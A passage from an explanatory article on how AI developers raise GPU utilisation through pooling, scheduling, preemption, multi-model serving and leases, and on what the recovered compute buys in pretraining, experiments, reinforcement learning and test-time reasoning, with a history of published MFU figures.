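standard deviation of total demand = σ × √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

| Correlation | Standard deviation of total demand | Chips needed | Average use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 4,000 | 24,000 | 67% |
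| 0.5 | 5,800 | 27,700 | 58% |
| 1 | 8,000 | 32,000 | 50% |

Even a correlation of 0.2 between teams' demand removes a third of the saving, and adding more teams would not help much. With independent demand, average use approaches 100% as the pool grows, but at a correlation of 0.2 it can never exceed 69%.

Teams in the same company often need chips at the same time, for example when they work in the same time zone or towards the same product launch. Alibaba's departments requested many more chips by day than by night, for both training and online services.

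The safety margin matters most for work that cannot wait, such as answering users. Most training jobs and experiments can queue. If enough of them are waiting, an operator can fill nearly all the spare capacity with them, as long as it can take the chips back when urgent work arrives.

### Choosing which job runs next

Many schedulers start by giving each team a fair share of the cluster and letting others borrow what it does not use. In a simple version, shares are based only on current use, which disadvantages teams that occasionally run large jobs. Suppose two teams have equal claims to 100 spare chips. Team A always has small jobs ready, while team B sometimes needs 80 chips at once. B's share at any moment is only 50, so its job may never start.

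NVIDIA's *Ensuring Balanced GPU Allocation in Kubernetes Clusters with Time-Based Fairshare* (2026) describes a scheduler that also counts past use. If A has used all 100 chips for three days, B moves ahead in the queue and can take 80 of them. If A uses the other 20, each team will have used 400 chip-days after five more days.

Backfilling runs smaller jobs on chips that would otherwise be idle while a large job waits. Suppose a job needs 800 chips on a cluster of 1,000, and 600 are busy until 6 p.m. At noon the scheduler reserves 800 chips for the large job from 6 p.m. and fills the 400 free chips with smaller jobs that should finish by then. This recovers up to 2,400 chip-hours without delaying the large job, but it depends on good estimates of how long jobs take. If a small job runs late on chips the large job needs, the scheduler must stop it or delay the large job.

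Preemption means stopping a running job to make room for a more important one. Alibaba sells low-priority capacity at a discount on the condition that it can take the chips back. Departments can also put a service on standby during quiet hours in return for a rebate. The service's program pauses but stays on the server, and a low-priority job uses its chips. When the department wants the chips back, the low-priority job has up to 60 seconds to save its work and free them. Jobs took 13 seconds on average to do this, and low-priority jobs used about 90% of the standby time.

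The scheduler chooses which jobs to stop by how much work they would lose:

cost of stopping a job = chips × time since its last checkpoint

If stopped, a job on 8 chips that last saved its progress 50 minutes ago would lose 6.7 chip-hours of work. A job on 16 chips that saved 10 minutes ago would lose 2.7, so stopping the larger job wastes less. Alibaba's method shortened the completion time of low-priority jobs by 24% compared with a simpler scheduler that stopped jobs at random.

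Alibaba's allocation rate was 93% with low-priority jobs included. Li and colleagues describe this as an increase from 68%, but 68% is the share for high-priority jobs alone, not the rate before the system existed. Without a cheaper option, departments would probably have run some of the low-priority jobs at high priority, so the true gain is likely to be smaller than 25 percentage points.

Many of the assigned chips still did little work. In Alibaba's online services, the median share of active multiprocessors was 6%. Departments rarely run two jobs on the same chip because one job can slow down the other, and large models often leave no free memory.

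Runway, which develops video-generation models, uses a similar combination of guaranteed shares, borrowing and preemption. Its *No Idle GPUs* reports that the company raised GPU utilisation by more than 20 percentage points. At night, Runway also lends chips from its user-facing services to researchers. The services and research jobs run on separate clusters, and *Borrowing the Night* reports that moving a server between them takes 20 to 60 minutes. If a server is free for eight hours and each move takes an hour, moving it there and back uses a quarter of that time.

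### Ai2's time budgets

Rules for sharing chips can fail because people adapt to them. At the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research institute in Seattle, about 150 researchers share thousands of NVIDIA GPUs. At any moment, they request two to three times as many GPUs as the institute has. *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*, an Ai2 post from October 2026, explains how the institute's old scheduler failed.

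Under the old system, researchers could choose a priority for each job and protect it from preemption, up to a limit for each team. Researchers gave up nothing by choosing high priority, so eventually every job that ran had it. Debugging jobs took too long to start, so some researchers ran jobs that did nothing, just to keep chips available for when they needed them. When engineers handled support requests, they spent most of that time negotiating with the owners of protected jobs on machines that needed repair.

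Ai2 first responded by giving important projects exclusive use of some chips. This recreated the problem of separate pools. Teams were ready to run experiments at different times, so one team's chips sat idle while another team waited.

The new scheduler gives projects a share of chip-time instead of particular chips. Managers divide the time in stages. If a programme receives 70% of the cluster's time and assigns half of that to one project, the project is entitled to 35%. All protected running time counts against the project's budget, including time spent on jobs that do nothing. Work outside the budget can still run on idle chips, but the scheduler may stop it at any time.

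Each protected job also has a guaranteed minimum running time, after which it may have to make room for others. Park (2026), in *Ai2의 GPU 인프라 개선 사례*, a Korean summary of the post, gives the results of a 30-day trial:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Promised chip-time that teams received | 98% overall, at least 90% for each of 15 allocations |
| Wait for debugging jobs, 90th percentile | From 2 hours to 30 seconds |
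| Machine repairs that needed manual intervention | Down 74% |
| Chips assigned to a job | 98% before and after |

The allocation rate in the last row is an incomplete measure. It did not change, even though some of the old jobs did nothing and the new scheduler removed the reason for running them. Most of the benefit came from giving chips to more valuable work and letting researchers fix errors sooner.

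The change made long interactive sessions less convenient, because their protection now lasts at most eight hours. Ai2 has not yet solved fragmentation, which still delays large jobs.

Giving each team a budget of chip-time also works better than rewarding high utilisation. Ai2 repeats a story from a 2011 paper about a search company that gave dedicated machines only to jobs with high utilisation, so users added infinite loops to their code. A time budget removes this incentive because wasted time leaves the team with less for real work.

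### Internal bidding at Google

Google has used a market to allocate some of its computing. In the Latent Space interview *The Professor of Outputmaxxing*, the investor Anjney Midha describes a scheduler that people now at his company, AMP, built on Borg, the software that manages Google's clusters. Teams had guaranteed capacity for their normal work. For extra work, they queued interruptible jobs and bid credits for chips. If one team bid ten credits and another five, the first team's job ran first.

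Bidding helps because a team usually knows better than a central manager how urgent its work is. The credits have to be scarce, or bids would rise just as priorities did at Ai2. Midha says that Google expected at least 96% of its machines to have work, and that 95% counted as an outage. He has an interest in the claim because AMP sells a similar service, but Ai2 reached 98%, so such rates are possible when enough jobs are waiting.

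The interviewer objected that a market can spread chips too thinly. He said this had caused Google to miss the chance to build GPT models before OpenAI, and cited an earlier interview with David Luan, who had worked at Google. Suppose 16 teams have equal credits on a cluster of 16,000 chips, and one wants 8,000 chips for three months. The run would take 24,000 chip-months, or two years of that team's credits. Unless other teams lend it theirs, it will probably run several smaller experiments instead.

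The internal market is probably not the only reason OpenAI moved first, but the objection to equal budgets is sound, because the value of a new idea may only become clear at a scale beyond any single team's budget. Leaders can solve this by giving one project a much larger budget, as Ai2's system allows, while letting teams compete for the remaining chip time.

Midha, by contrast, argues that central leaders at Google have dropped promising research to concentrate on other projects. Allocating chips through a market protects more ideas from such decisions, but makes it harder to commit many chips to a large, risky project. Better scheduling software cannot determine how much of a cluster should go to large, risky projects and how much to other ideas.

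### Many models that few people use

Cloud companies that offer hundreds of models normally need at least one chip for each model to hold its parameters, even if hardly anyone uses that model. On Alibaba Cloud's marketplace, 94.1% of 779 models received 1.35% of the requests but took up 17.7% of about 30,000 GPUs. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets such models share chips.

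Keeping several models on one chip helps only a little, because its memory usually has room for just two or three. A server can instead load models when requests arrive. Earlier systems of this kind finished all the current requests for one model before switching to another. They therefore needed a chip for every model with a request in progress:

active models = number of models × (1 − e^(−requests per second × seconds per request))

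If 100 models each receive a request every 27 seconds on average, and each answer takes 17 seconds, about 47 models are active at once. The system would still need 47 chips, or about one for every two models.

Aegaeon can switch a chip from one model to another in the middle of an answer. Suppose users read 10 tokens per second and the chip can generate 40 per second for each user. One second of work then produces enough text for four seconds of reading. If each switch takes a third of a second, the chip can serve three models in turn before the first user runs out of text. The server saves the KV cache of each unfinished answer and reloads it when that model's turn comes again.

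This only works if switching is fast. Restarting the serving software, clearing memory and loading another model can take tens of seconds. Aegaeon keeps most of the software running and stores the models in the server's ordinary memory. It often loads the next model while the current one is still running. These changes cut the switching time by up to 97%, to less than a second.

In a test in which each model received one request every ten seconds, 16 H800 GPUs served up to 70 models and met at least 90% of the deadlines for individual tokens. Xiang and colleagues report this as seven models per GPU, counting only the ten GPUs used for decode. Including the six used for prefill, the figure is 4.4. MuxServe, a system that keeps several models in memory, managed at most two per GPU.

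Aegaeon's advantage depends on having time to switch. The main test allowed 10 seconds before the first token and 100 milliseconds for each later one. When the team cut these limits to a fifth, Aegaeon no longer did better than MuxServe.

Before Aegaeon, Alibaba's live service used 1,192 H20 chips to run 47 models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. With Aegaeon it needed 213, a saving of 82%. Average GPU utilisation rose to 48.1%, from between 13.3% and 33.9% on the earlier servers. Utilisation therefore rose by a factor of at most 3.6, while the number of chips fell by a factor of 5.6, so higher utilisation alone does not explain the saving. Larger batches may explain some of the rest.

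The 82% saving applies only to the models in this deployment. If Alibaba could save the same share on all the marketplace's rarely used models, it would free about 4,350 chips, or 14.5% of the 30,000. The gain would be much smaller for a company that serves only a few popular models, because its chips already have a steady supply of requests.

### AMP's proposed compute grid

Midha wants to extend pooling to different companies. He compares AMP to an electricity grid operator. In his example, a steel factory needs power mostly at night and a shoe mill mostly by day, so they can share generators that would otherwise run at half capacity. AMP likewise offers AI companies a guaranteed amount of computing and lets them use more when they need it.

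AMP, which does not own chips, combines capacity from several cloud providers, supplies it at cost to the companies it invests in, and resells the excess at a modest profit, according to Sources' *The 'AI Coachella' prof's plan for the data center backlash*. In May 2026, Midha said thousands of chips were already running through AMP and several hundred megawatts of capacity would follow by the end of the year. The Information reported that he had been trying to raise more than $10 billion.

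AMP estimates that 30–40% of the computing capacity at independent AI labs is idle. AMP probably means that chips have no work, because if it meant unused operations, the labs' MFU would be 60–70%, which Midha calls the best in the industry. Filling all the idle time would raise the labs' output by 43–67% at the same MFU. That is an upper limit based on AMP's own estimate, and AMP would profit from filling the idle time and has not published data to support the figure.

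The grid comparison is weakest in assuming that customers' demand peaks at different times. AI labs compete for the same customers and often want the newest chips at the same time, whereas a steel factory and a shoe mill have little reason to be busy together. Labs could still gain from sharing because their training runs start and end at different times. But Midha's plans suggest large swings in demand. He wants a constant base of 1.2 gigawatts, which AMP had not fully secured at the time of the interview, and estimates that its customers will need about six gigawatts for peaks over the next four years. If many of those peaks coincide, AMP will need nearly as much capacity as the labs would separately.

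Computing is also harder to move than electricity. AMP cannot simply combine spare chips from five clouds into one large training cluster, because the links between the clouds would be too slow. Labs would have to copy their data to each new site and trust its operator with their models. Small experiments and batches of inference suit such a grid better than the largest training runs.

### SpaceX's leases to Anthropic and Google

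Companies have obtained far more computing through ordinary leases. In 2025, before SpaceX acquired xAI, the Colossus data centre in Memphis reportedly used less than half its computing capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*. Anthropic had too little capacity. It restricted subscribers' use of Claude at busy times, then lifted the restrictions after leasing the 300-megawatt Colossus 1, according to *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (Alderson, 2026).

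Anthropic's first agreements with SpaceX, in May 2026, were for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, nearly $45 billion in total (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). They also covered part of the newer Colossus II, where SpaceX was training Grok 5, according to SpaceX's stock-market prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). The companies have since expanded the arrangement, and Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which SpaceX expected to do in December.

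Google's lease covers at least 110,000 NVIDIA GPUs for $920 million a month, from October 2026 to June 2029. Google described it as "bridge capacity" to meet unexpectedly high demand for its Gemini Enterprise agents, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Google Are Paying SpaceX $2.17 Billion Every Month*. If Google receives exactly 110,000 GPUs, it pays about $11.50 per GPU-hour, including the supporting equipment. Leaving all of them idle for one hour would waste almost $1.3 million.

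These leases let companies with unmet demand use chips that might otherwise sit idle. If a cluster has work for 45% of its chips and a tenant can keep 90% busy at the same MFU, the cluster's useful output doubles. The actual gain is unknown because neither Anthropic nor Google publishes how well it uses the leased chips. Without the leases, some of the capacity might also have gone to Grok. IBTimes UK's *Why is Anthropic Paying Elon Musk's SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month?* reports that Elon Musk said in May his company did not need all of it, and that SpaceX said in its prospectus that enough remained for its own models.

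A lease does not pool demand as a shared cluster does. The tenant keeps the chips for months, including hours when it needs few of them, and the owner cannot use them when its own demand briefly rises. The contracts are still flexible by data-centre standards. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that either side can end Anthropic's agreements by giving 90 days' notice, from January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. Google can also leave on 90 days' notice from 2027, but Musk says Google wants more capacity, according to *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026).

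Efficiency was probably not the only motive. Alderson points out that the deals improved SpaceX's accounts shortly before it sold shares to the public, and that Google is one of its major shareholders. Anthropic later expanded its lease, which suggests that its demand for chips was real. Whatever the motives, the leases have shown SpaceX how much it can earn by renting out idle chips. Musk has reportedly told employees that revenue per GPU matters more than benchmark scores.

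### The 5% figure for business clusters

Cast AI, which sells software for managing cloud computing, found far lower GPU utilisation among businesses. In its 2026 report, utilisation averaged 5% across tens of thousands of clusters on Amazon, Microsoft and Google clouds, according to TechRadar's *'5% utilization is a math fail'*. Cast AI concludes that businesses pay for about 20 times as much GPU capacity as they use.

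The company benefits from reporting a low number because it sells a remedy. It also took the measurements before any optimisation, so they show its potential customers at their worst. But the problem is plausible. New chips can take a long time to arrive, so businesses keep idle ones in case they need them later, which makes the shortage worse for everyone else.

The twentyfold improvement implied by 5% average use overstates how many chips these businesses could give up. A service that uses 5% of a chip on average may need the whole chip at its busiest moment, and it always needs enough memory for its model. The best organisation in the survey reached 49% on H200s and 30% on H100s. Matching those rates would be a six- to tenfold improvement on the average.

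The survey reveals little about leading AI developers because they have long queues of training jobs and experiments that can fill idle chips, while a typical business may have only a few small services. NVIDIA found that jobs holding GPUs without using them wasted about 5.5% of its research clusters' capacity. It reduced this to about 1%, partly with software that automatically stops such jobs.

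NVIDIA's figure looks very different from Cast AI's partly because NVIDIA counts a job as idle only after a full hour without GPU activity. A job that used its chip for one minute in every hour would never count as idle, even though the chip's average utilisation would be below 2%. On NVIDIA's research clusters, jobs that used their chips inefficiently were a more common source of waste than chips without a job.

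## What more useful compute buys in capability

Recovered compute can go into pretraining, experiments, reinforcement learning or longer reasoning. All four improve results, with diminishing returns, but their limits differ.

### Larger and longer training runs

Researchers describe the benefit of pretraining compute with scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss and that they fit to the results of many training runs. DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 split the loss into three parts:

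loss = E + A / parameters^α + B / tokens^β

E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for a perfect model because text is never fully predictable. It was 1.69 in the study. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data. If a developer divides compute well between parameters and tokens, the reducible part of the loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.154, according to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026). Doubling compute therefore cuts the reducible part by about 10% (2^(−0.154) ≈ 0.90). Halving the reducible part would take about 90 times as much compute.

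The effect on the total loss is much smaller. If the total is 2.0, the reducible part is 0.31, and doubling compute lowers the total by 1.6%. At that loss, closing the 1.5% gap in NVIDIA's 4-bit training run would take nearly twice the compute. The exponent from Kaplan and colleagues implies about 35% more compute, but their formula has no irreducible part. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that leaving this part out gives much worse fits and exponents that are far too low.

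The exact exponent is uncertain. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the fitting in one of DeepMind's three methods had stopped too early, and that rounding had distorted the published constants. If the exponent were 0.18, doubling compute would cut the reducible loss by 12% instead of 10%. DeepMind's main advice, to use about 20 training tokens per parameter, is more robust. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that it holds despite sizable errors in the parameter counts.

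A model of fixed size can still gain from more data. Near the best ratio of tokens to parameters, a little extra compute helps about as much whether it goes into parameters or tokens, because otherwise a different ratio would be better. A team that has already chosen a model size near this ratio can therefore use a 25% efficiency gain to train on more tokens and get nearly the full benefit. Extra tokens help less far above the ratio, because they don't reduce the part of the loss that comes from the model's limited size.

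Developers train on far more than the recommended 20 tokens per parameter because smaller models are cheaper to run. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates that models shrink by about 42% a year relative to the size the Chinchilla formula recommends. Beam's 23.8 trillion tokens come to about 1,000 per active parameter, although the rule of 20 comes from dense models and may not suit mixture-of-experts models.

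The supply of data limits this route. To use twice the compute on a model of the same size, Reflection would have needed almost 48 trillion tokens. Enlarging the model as well would reduce the requirement to about 34 trillion. Developers who run short of good text can repeat it or have models write more. Recovered chip-hours can be used to generate this synthetic text, but it helps only if it teaches the new model something. Small models also have limited capacity. Ruiloba Portilla cites research that found a critical size below which models cannot learn rare and complex tasks, even with unlimited data.

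### From loss to finished tasks

A 10% cut in reducible loss can improve performance on a given task by more or less than 10%. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, most of which has little to do with any given task. Many tasks also require a long series of correct steps. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it finishes the task 12% of the time. Halving its error rate per step raises that to 36%. For a model that already gets 99% of steps right, halving the error rate raises success only from 82% to 90%.

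Loss is still a good guide when comparing models trained in the same way. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on chess games and tested them on puzzles that require every move to be right. The best split of compute between parameters and tokens was nearly the same for loss as for puzzle scores. Loss after pretraining also predicted how well the models did after reinforcement learning.

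### What a gain is worth in months

Another way to judge an efficiency gain is to ask how long the developer would otherwise have waited for the same amount of compute. The compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. At that rate:

months gained = 12 × ln(gain) / ln(5)

Growth may slow, and each gain would then equal a longer period of growth. The last column below assumes growth of 2.5 times a year, which is Epoch AI's estimate of how fast quarterly sales of AI computing power have been growing.

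| Gain in useful compute | Cut in reducible loss | Months gained at 5× a year | Months gained at 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 25% (MFU from 40% to 50%) | 3.4% | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 100% | 10% | 5.2 | 9.1 |
| 355% (MFU from 11% to 50%, xAI's target) | 21% | 11.3 | 19.8 |

These are one-off gains. A developer that raises MFU from 40% to 50% moves 1.7 months ahead of where it would have been and stays that far ahead, but its compute does not grow any faster afterwards. To turn fivefold annual growth into 6.25-fold growth, it would have to repeat that 25% gain every year.

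A gain of 1.7 months is a small step in capability. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, or about 2 points in 1.7 months. The gain from compute alone would be smaller, because algorithms and data improved over the same period. Better algorithms can bring much larger gains. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the company's new pretraining recipe matches the capability of its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. By the same formula, a tenfold gain is equivalent to 17 months.

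### More experiments

The conversion into months assumes that the final training run gets its usual share of the recovered compute. That share is small. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared what three companies spent on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of training the models they released:

| Company | Spending on research compute | Share for final training runs |
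|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (year to September 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (year to June 2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, and unreleased models. These shares are rough estimates. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models, whose training cost is especially uncertain.

The table shows spending rather than operations, and research jobs usually do less useful work per dollar because chips sit idle between runs, jobs fail, and researchers stop to debug them. Engineers also have less reason to tune short experiments, since a week of work to make a run 10% faster is worthwhile for a three-month run but not for a two-hour test.

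This makes research the larger target for efficiency work. Suppose a developer has 100 units of chip-time and uses 10 for the final run. A 25% efficiency gain would free 2 units if it applied to the final run and 18 if it applied to everything else. In principle, adding those 18 units to the final run would make it 2.8 times as large, which is worth almost eight months. But much of the freed time would come as scattered hours on small groups of chips, and a larger final run needs larger experiments to prepare for it.

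Experiments can find improvements that no amount of extra training would bring. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* describes a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, including 100,000 for the largest run. In one experiment, computing the model's last layer in 32-bit arithmetic raised the estimated ceiling on its score from 52% to 61%. Some methods in the study looked better in short runs but did worse in long ones, so small tests were not enough to choose between methods.

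The value of extra experiments depends on whether researchers can keep up with them. If an experiment takes two days to run and three days to design, program and interpret, chips that are twice as fast shorten the cycle from five days to four, and no chip could shorten it below three. Researchers can run several experiments in parallel, but someone still has to decide which to run and what the results mean. At Ai2, requests for GPUs far exceed the supply, so chips are clearly a tighter limit than researchers' time. AI agents that design and run experiments themselves, as in the search for faster kernels, would make chips the tighter limit in more places.

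### More reinforcement learning

Scores in reinforcement learning have a maximum of 100%, so they cannot keep rising at a constant rate. The same 400,000-hour study fits them with an S-shaped curve:

score = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (midpoint / compute)^B)

The midpoint is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60%, and B is 1. At the midpoint it scores 40%. Three successive doublings of compute raise this to 47%, 52% and 56%. A 25% efficiency gain at the midpoint adds about 2 points.

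Better utilisation helps a model improve faster during training but does little to raise the level at which its performance plateaus. PipelineRL's advantage over the conventional method, for example, was mainly speed. Larger models and longer answers raised the plateau more. A mixture-of-experts model passed an 8-billion-parameter model's final score with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

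For the 8-billion-parameter model, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours correctly predicted the score at 100,000, but the test problems resembled the training problems. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, also tested models on other kinds of tasks. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps of two training runs and extended them to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. The predictions were reliable for mathematics but much less so for coding and planning. A model trained only on mathematics kept improving by about the same amount with each doubling of compute, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off.

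Their models also lost some abilities. On many benchmarks, the trained model was more likely to solve a problem on the first try, but solved fewer problems than the original model given 1,024 tries each. Part of the gain from reinforcement learning is reliability on problems the model could already solve occasionally. However, on one planning task where the original model rarely succeeded, the share of problems solved within 1,024 tries rose from 34% to 51%.

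The best way to divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning depends on the budget. For Shen and colleagues' 20-million-parameter chess model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. When the base model was weak, extra pretraining helped more. In a separate test with a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text, longer pretraining also made the later reinforcement learning more productive. More efficient pretraining can therefore improve both the base model and the gains from later reinforcement learning.

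This route has its own data shortage. If all 16 attempts at a problem get the same score, the model learns nothing from them, so developers need problems that are neither too easy nor too hard. As models improve, more problems become too easy to be useful. In the 400,000-hour study, extra compute meant going through the same 53,000 problems again, and the team dropped those the model had come to solve at least 90% of the time.

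### More reasoning per question

Developers can also spend compute after training by letting a model write more tokens before its final answer. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured this at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) with up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. Models could use up to 100 million tokens per task and submit answers repeatedly.

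Raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved results on software tasks by about 25%, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. In AISI's earlier tests on cybersecurity tasks, each doubling of the limit added about the same number of percentage points. If software tasks follow the same pattern, a doubling would improve results by 7–8%. A 25% efficiency gain is about a third of a doubling, so it would improve results by 2–3%.

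The gains look larger when measured by the length of tasks that models can finish. AISI estimates that the best models could complete cybersecurity tasks 80% of the time if the tasks took an expert about 2 hours and the models had 2.5 million tokens, or if the tasks took 14 hours and the models had 50 million. Using 20 times the tokens thus let them complete tasks seven times as long. Newer models gained more from large token budgets than older ones did.

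Extra reasoning helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within the usual token budget. In some of AISI's tests, the model also learned whether each answer was correct. Users who don't know the answer can't give the model this feedback, so these results overstate the benefit they would get from more tokens.

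Very long runs show diminishing returns even where feedback is good. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four agents up to 100 million tokens for problems such as writing faster GPU kernels, where software scores every attempt. They compared the agents' progress with making many independent attempts and keeping the best. If one person makes ten attempts and another makes one, and each attempt is equally likely to be the best, the first person wins with odds of 10 to 1, which is a 400-point lead on the Elo scale used for chess ratings. Independent attempts therefore gain 400 points for every tenfold increase in compute.

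At small budgets, several agents did better than this because they built on their earlier work. At the largest budgets, all of them gained less than 400 points per tenfold increase in budget. Starting again can then be a better use of tokens than continuing. On one packing puzzle, three sessions that shared 100 million tokens beat a single long session by 264 points and ten short ones by 355. The strongest human contestants, though, kept improving for days. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), longer runs sometimes lowered accuracy because the accumulated history led agents to abandon correct answers.

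Reasoning can partly replace training. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, Ruiloba Portilla found that models trained with a tenth of the compute needed 1.6 million tokens to match the score that others reached with 111,000. That is about 14 times as many, although the article gives the ratio as 10^1.4, or 25. The comparison is rough because the models also differ in age and design. A developer pays for training once but for reasoning with every question, so replacing training with reasoning is attractive for a few hard problems but expensive for a popular service.

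### Savings that go into larger runs

AI developers' total use of computing power has kept growing so far, although they could use efficiency gains to do the same work with fewer chips. OpenAI's computing capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and about 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025.

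In economics, a rebound effect occurs when greater efficiency leads people to use more of something. If the compute needed per token halves but people use three times as many tokens, total compute rises by 50%. Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025), in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, looked for this effect in 234 AI models released over about a decade. Chips became far more energy-efficient, yet the energy used per training run grew exponentially. Runs on more efficient chips also tended to use more energy in total.

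The pattern is similar for running models. Token use grew more than 25-fold in a year as prices for highly capable models fell, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026). Newer models also need fewer tokens for the same work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than its predecessor on a test of professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost.

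This does not prove that efficiency caused the growth, because better models would have attracted more users and investment even at constant prices. Morand and colleagues' data also provide little evidence about utilisation. For the many models whose training time was unknown, they assumed that chips ran at about 27% of their peak rate, so their estimates for those models could not reflect any improvement in utilisation.

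The chip shortage is a stronger reason to expect developers to use whatever compute they recover. Even SpaceX, which had more chips than its own teams could use well, rented chips to competitors.

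## How much these gains have contributed so far

Since 2020, developers have trained their largest models on more chips and much faster ones. The share of the chips' peak rate that developers use roughly doubled between 2020 and 2022 and has hardly risen since.

### Published MFU since GPT-3

The table lists the MFU of large training runs and tests, always measured against the chips' 16-bit peak rate. The last column shows the useful work of the whole cluster.

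| Run | Chips | MFU | Useful operations per second (× 10¹⁸) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 10,000 V100s | About 21% | 0.26 |
| Megatron-LM test (2021) | 3,072 A100s | About 39% | 0.37 |
| PaLM (2022) | 6,144 TPU v4s | 46% | 0.78 |
| MegaScale test (2024) | 12,288 A100s | 55% | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 16,384 H100s | 38–41%, and 43% on half the chips | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2,048 H800s | 39% | 0.79 |
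| Llama 4 (2025) | About 32,000 H100s | 39% | 12.5 |
| Beam (2026) | 6,144 GB300s | 21% | 2.9 |
| NVIDIA test with 2 trillion parameters (2026) | 12,288 GB300s | About 47% | 13.0 |

Some of these figures need conversion or calculation. OpenAI did not publish an MFU for GPT-3, but the training took 3.14 × 10²³ operations, which 10,000 V100s could do in 2.9 days at their peak rate of 125 trillion operations per second each. By outside estimates the training took 14.8 days, so the MFU was about 20%. The more common figure of 21% is probably higher because it includes attention. The Megatron-LM team reported 52% of the peak rate, but that included recomputed work. Excluding that work, using the 8-to-6 ratio, gives an MFU of about 39%.

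The training runs up to Llama 3.1 used 16-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 did most of their multiplications at 8 bits, so their MFU would be only about 20% if measured against the chips' peak 8-bit speed.

From GPT-3 to Llama 4, the useful output of the cluster grew 48-fold. The number of chips grew 3.2-fold, the peak rate of each chip 7.9-fold and MFU 1.9-fold. Because the factors multiply, their logarithms show how much each contributed:

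share of growth = ln(growth of the factor) / ln(total growth)

By this measure, faster chips account for 54% of the growth, more chips for 30% and better utilisation for 16%. If the comparison started from PaLM instead of GPT-3, the contribution of utilisation would be slightly negative.

Beam had about the same MFU in 2026 as GPT-3 had in 2020, but each of its chips did about 470 trillion useful operations per second, 18 times as many as the 26 trillion done by each of GPT-3's.

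The series has few data points and over-represents well-tuned runs. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their MFU, and several of the best figures come from short tests. There is also no comparable history of allocation rates or goodput, so the table omits improvements like the one Google made for its first Gemini models.

### Utilisation in the growth of training compute

Epoch AI made a broader estimate of how much each cause contributed to the growth in training compute since 2018. The analysis covers the largest models of each period, and the table gives the median estimates.

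| Factor | Growth per year | Share of the three |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 41% |
| Length of the training run | 1.53× | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 27% |

Only 22 models had an estimate of utilisation. Among these, utilisation rose about 1.1-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.0 to 1.2. If included as a fourth factor, it would account for 7% of the growth, with an interval of 0% to 12%, but Epoch AI left it out of the main analysis.

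A cross-check shows no sign of a larger contribution. For models with data on all three main factors, the product of those factors grew 4.27-fold a year, while recorded training compute grew 4.17-fold, so the three factors account for all the growth without any rise in utilisation. This check is weak because outsiders often estimate training compute by assuming a typical utilisation, and such estimates cannot reveal a trend in utilisation.

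The possible contribution of higher utilisation is also limited, because MFU cannot exceed 100%. Starting from GPT-3's 21%, it could rise at most 4.8-fold. Training compute growing 4.17-fold a year increases about 1,260-fold in five years. On a logarithmic scale, even perfect utilisation would have accounted for only 22% of that growth, and for 11% of the growth over ten years.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

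A more controlled case is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100s. The model may use at most about 124 million parameters per token, roughly the size of the smallest GPT-2, and must reach a loss of 3.28. Entrants publish their code and training logs, so outsiders can estimate how much of each improvement came from needing fewer operations and how much from running them faster.

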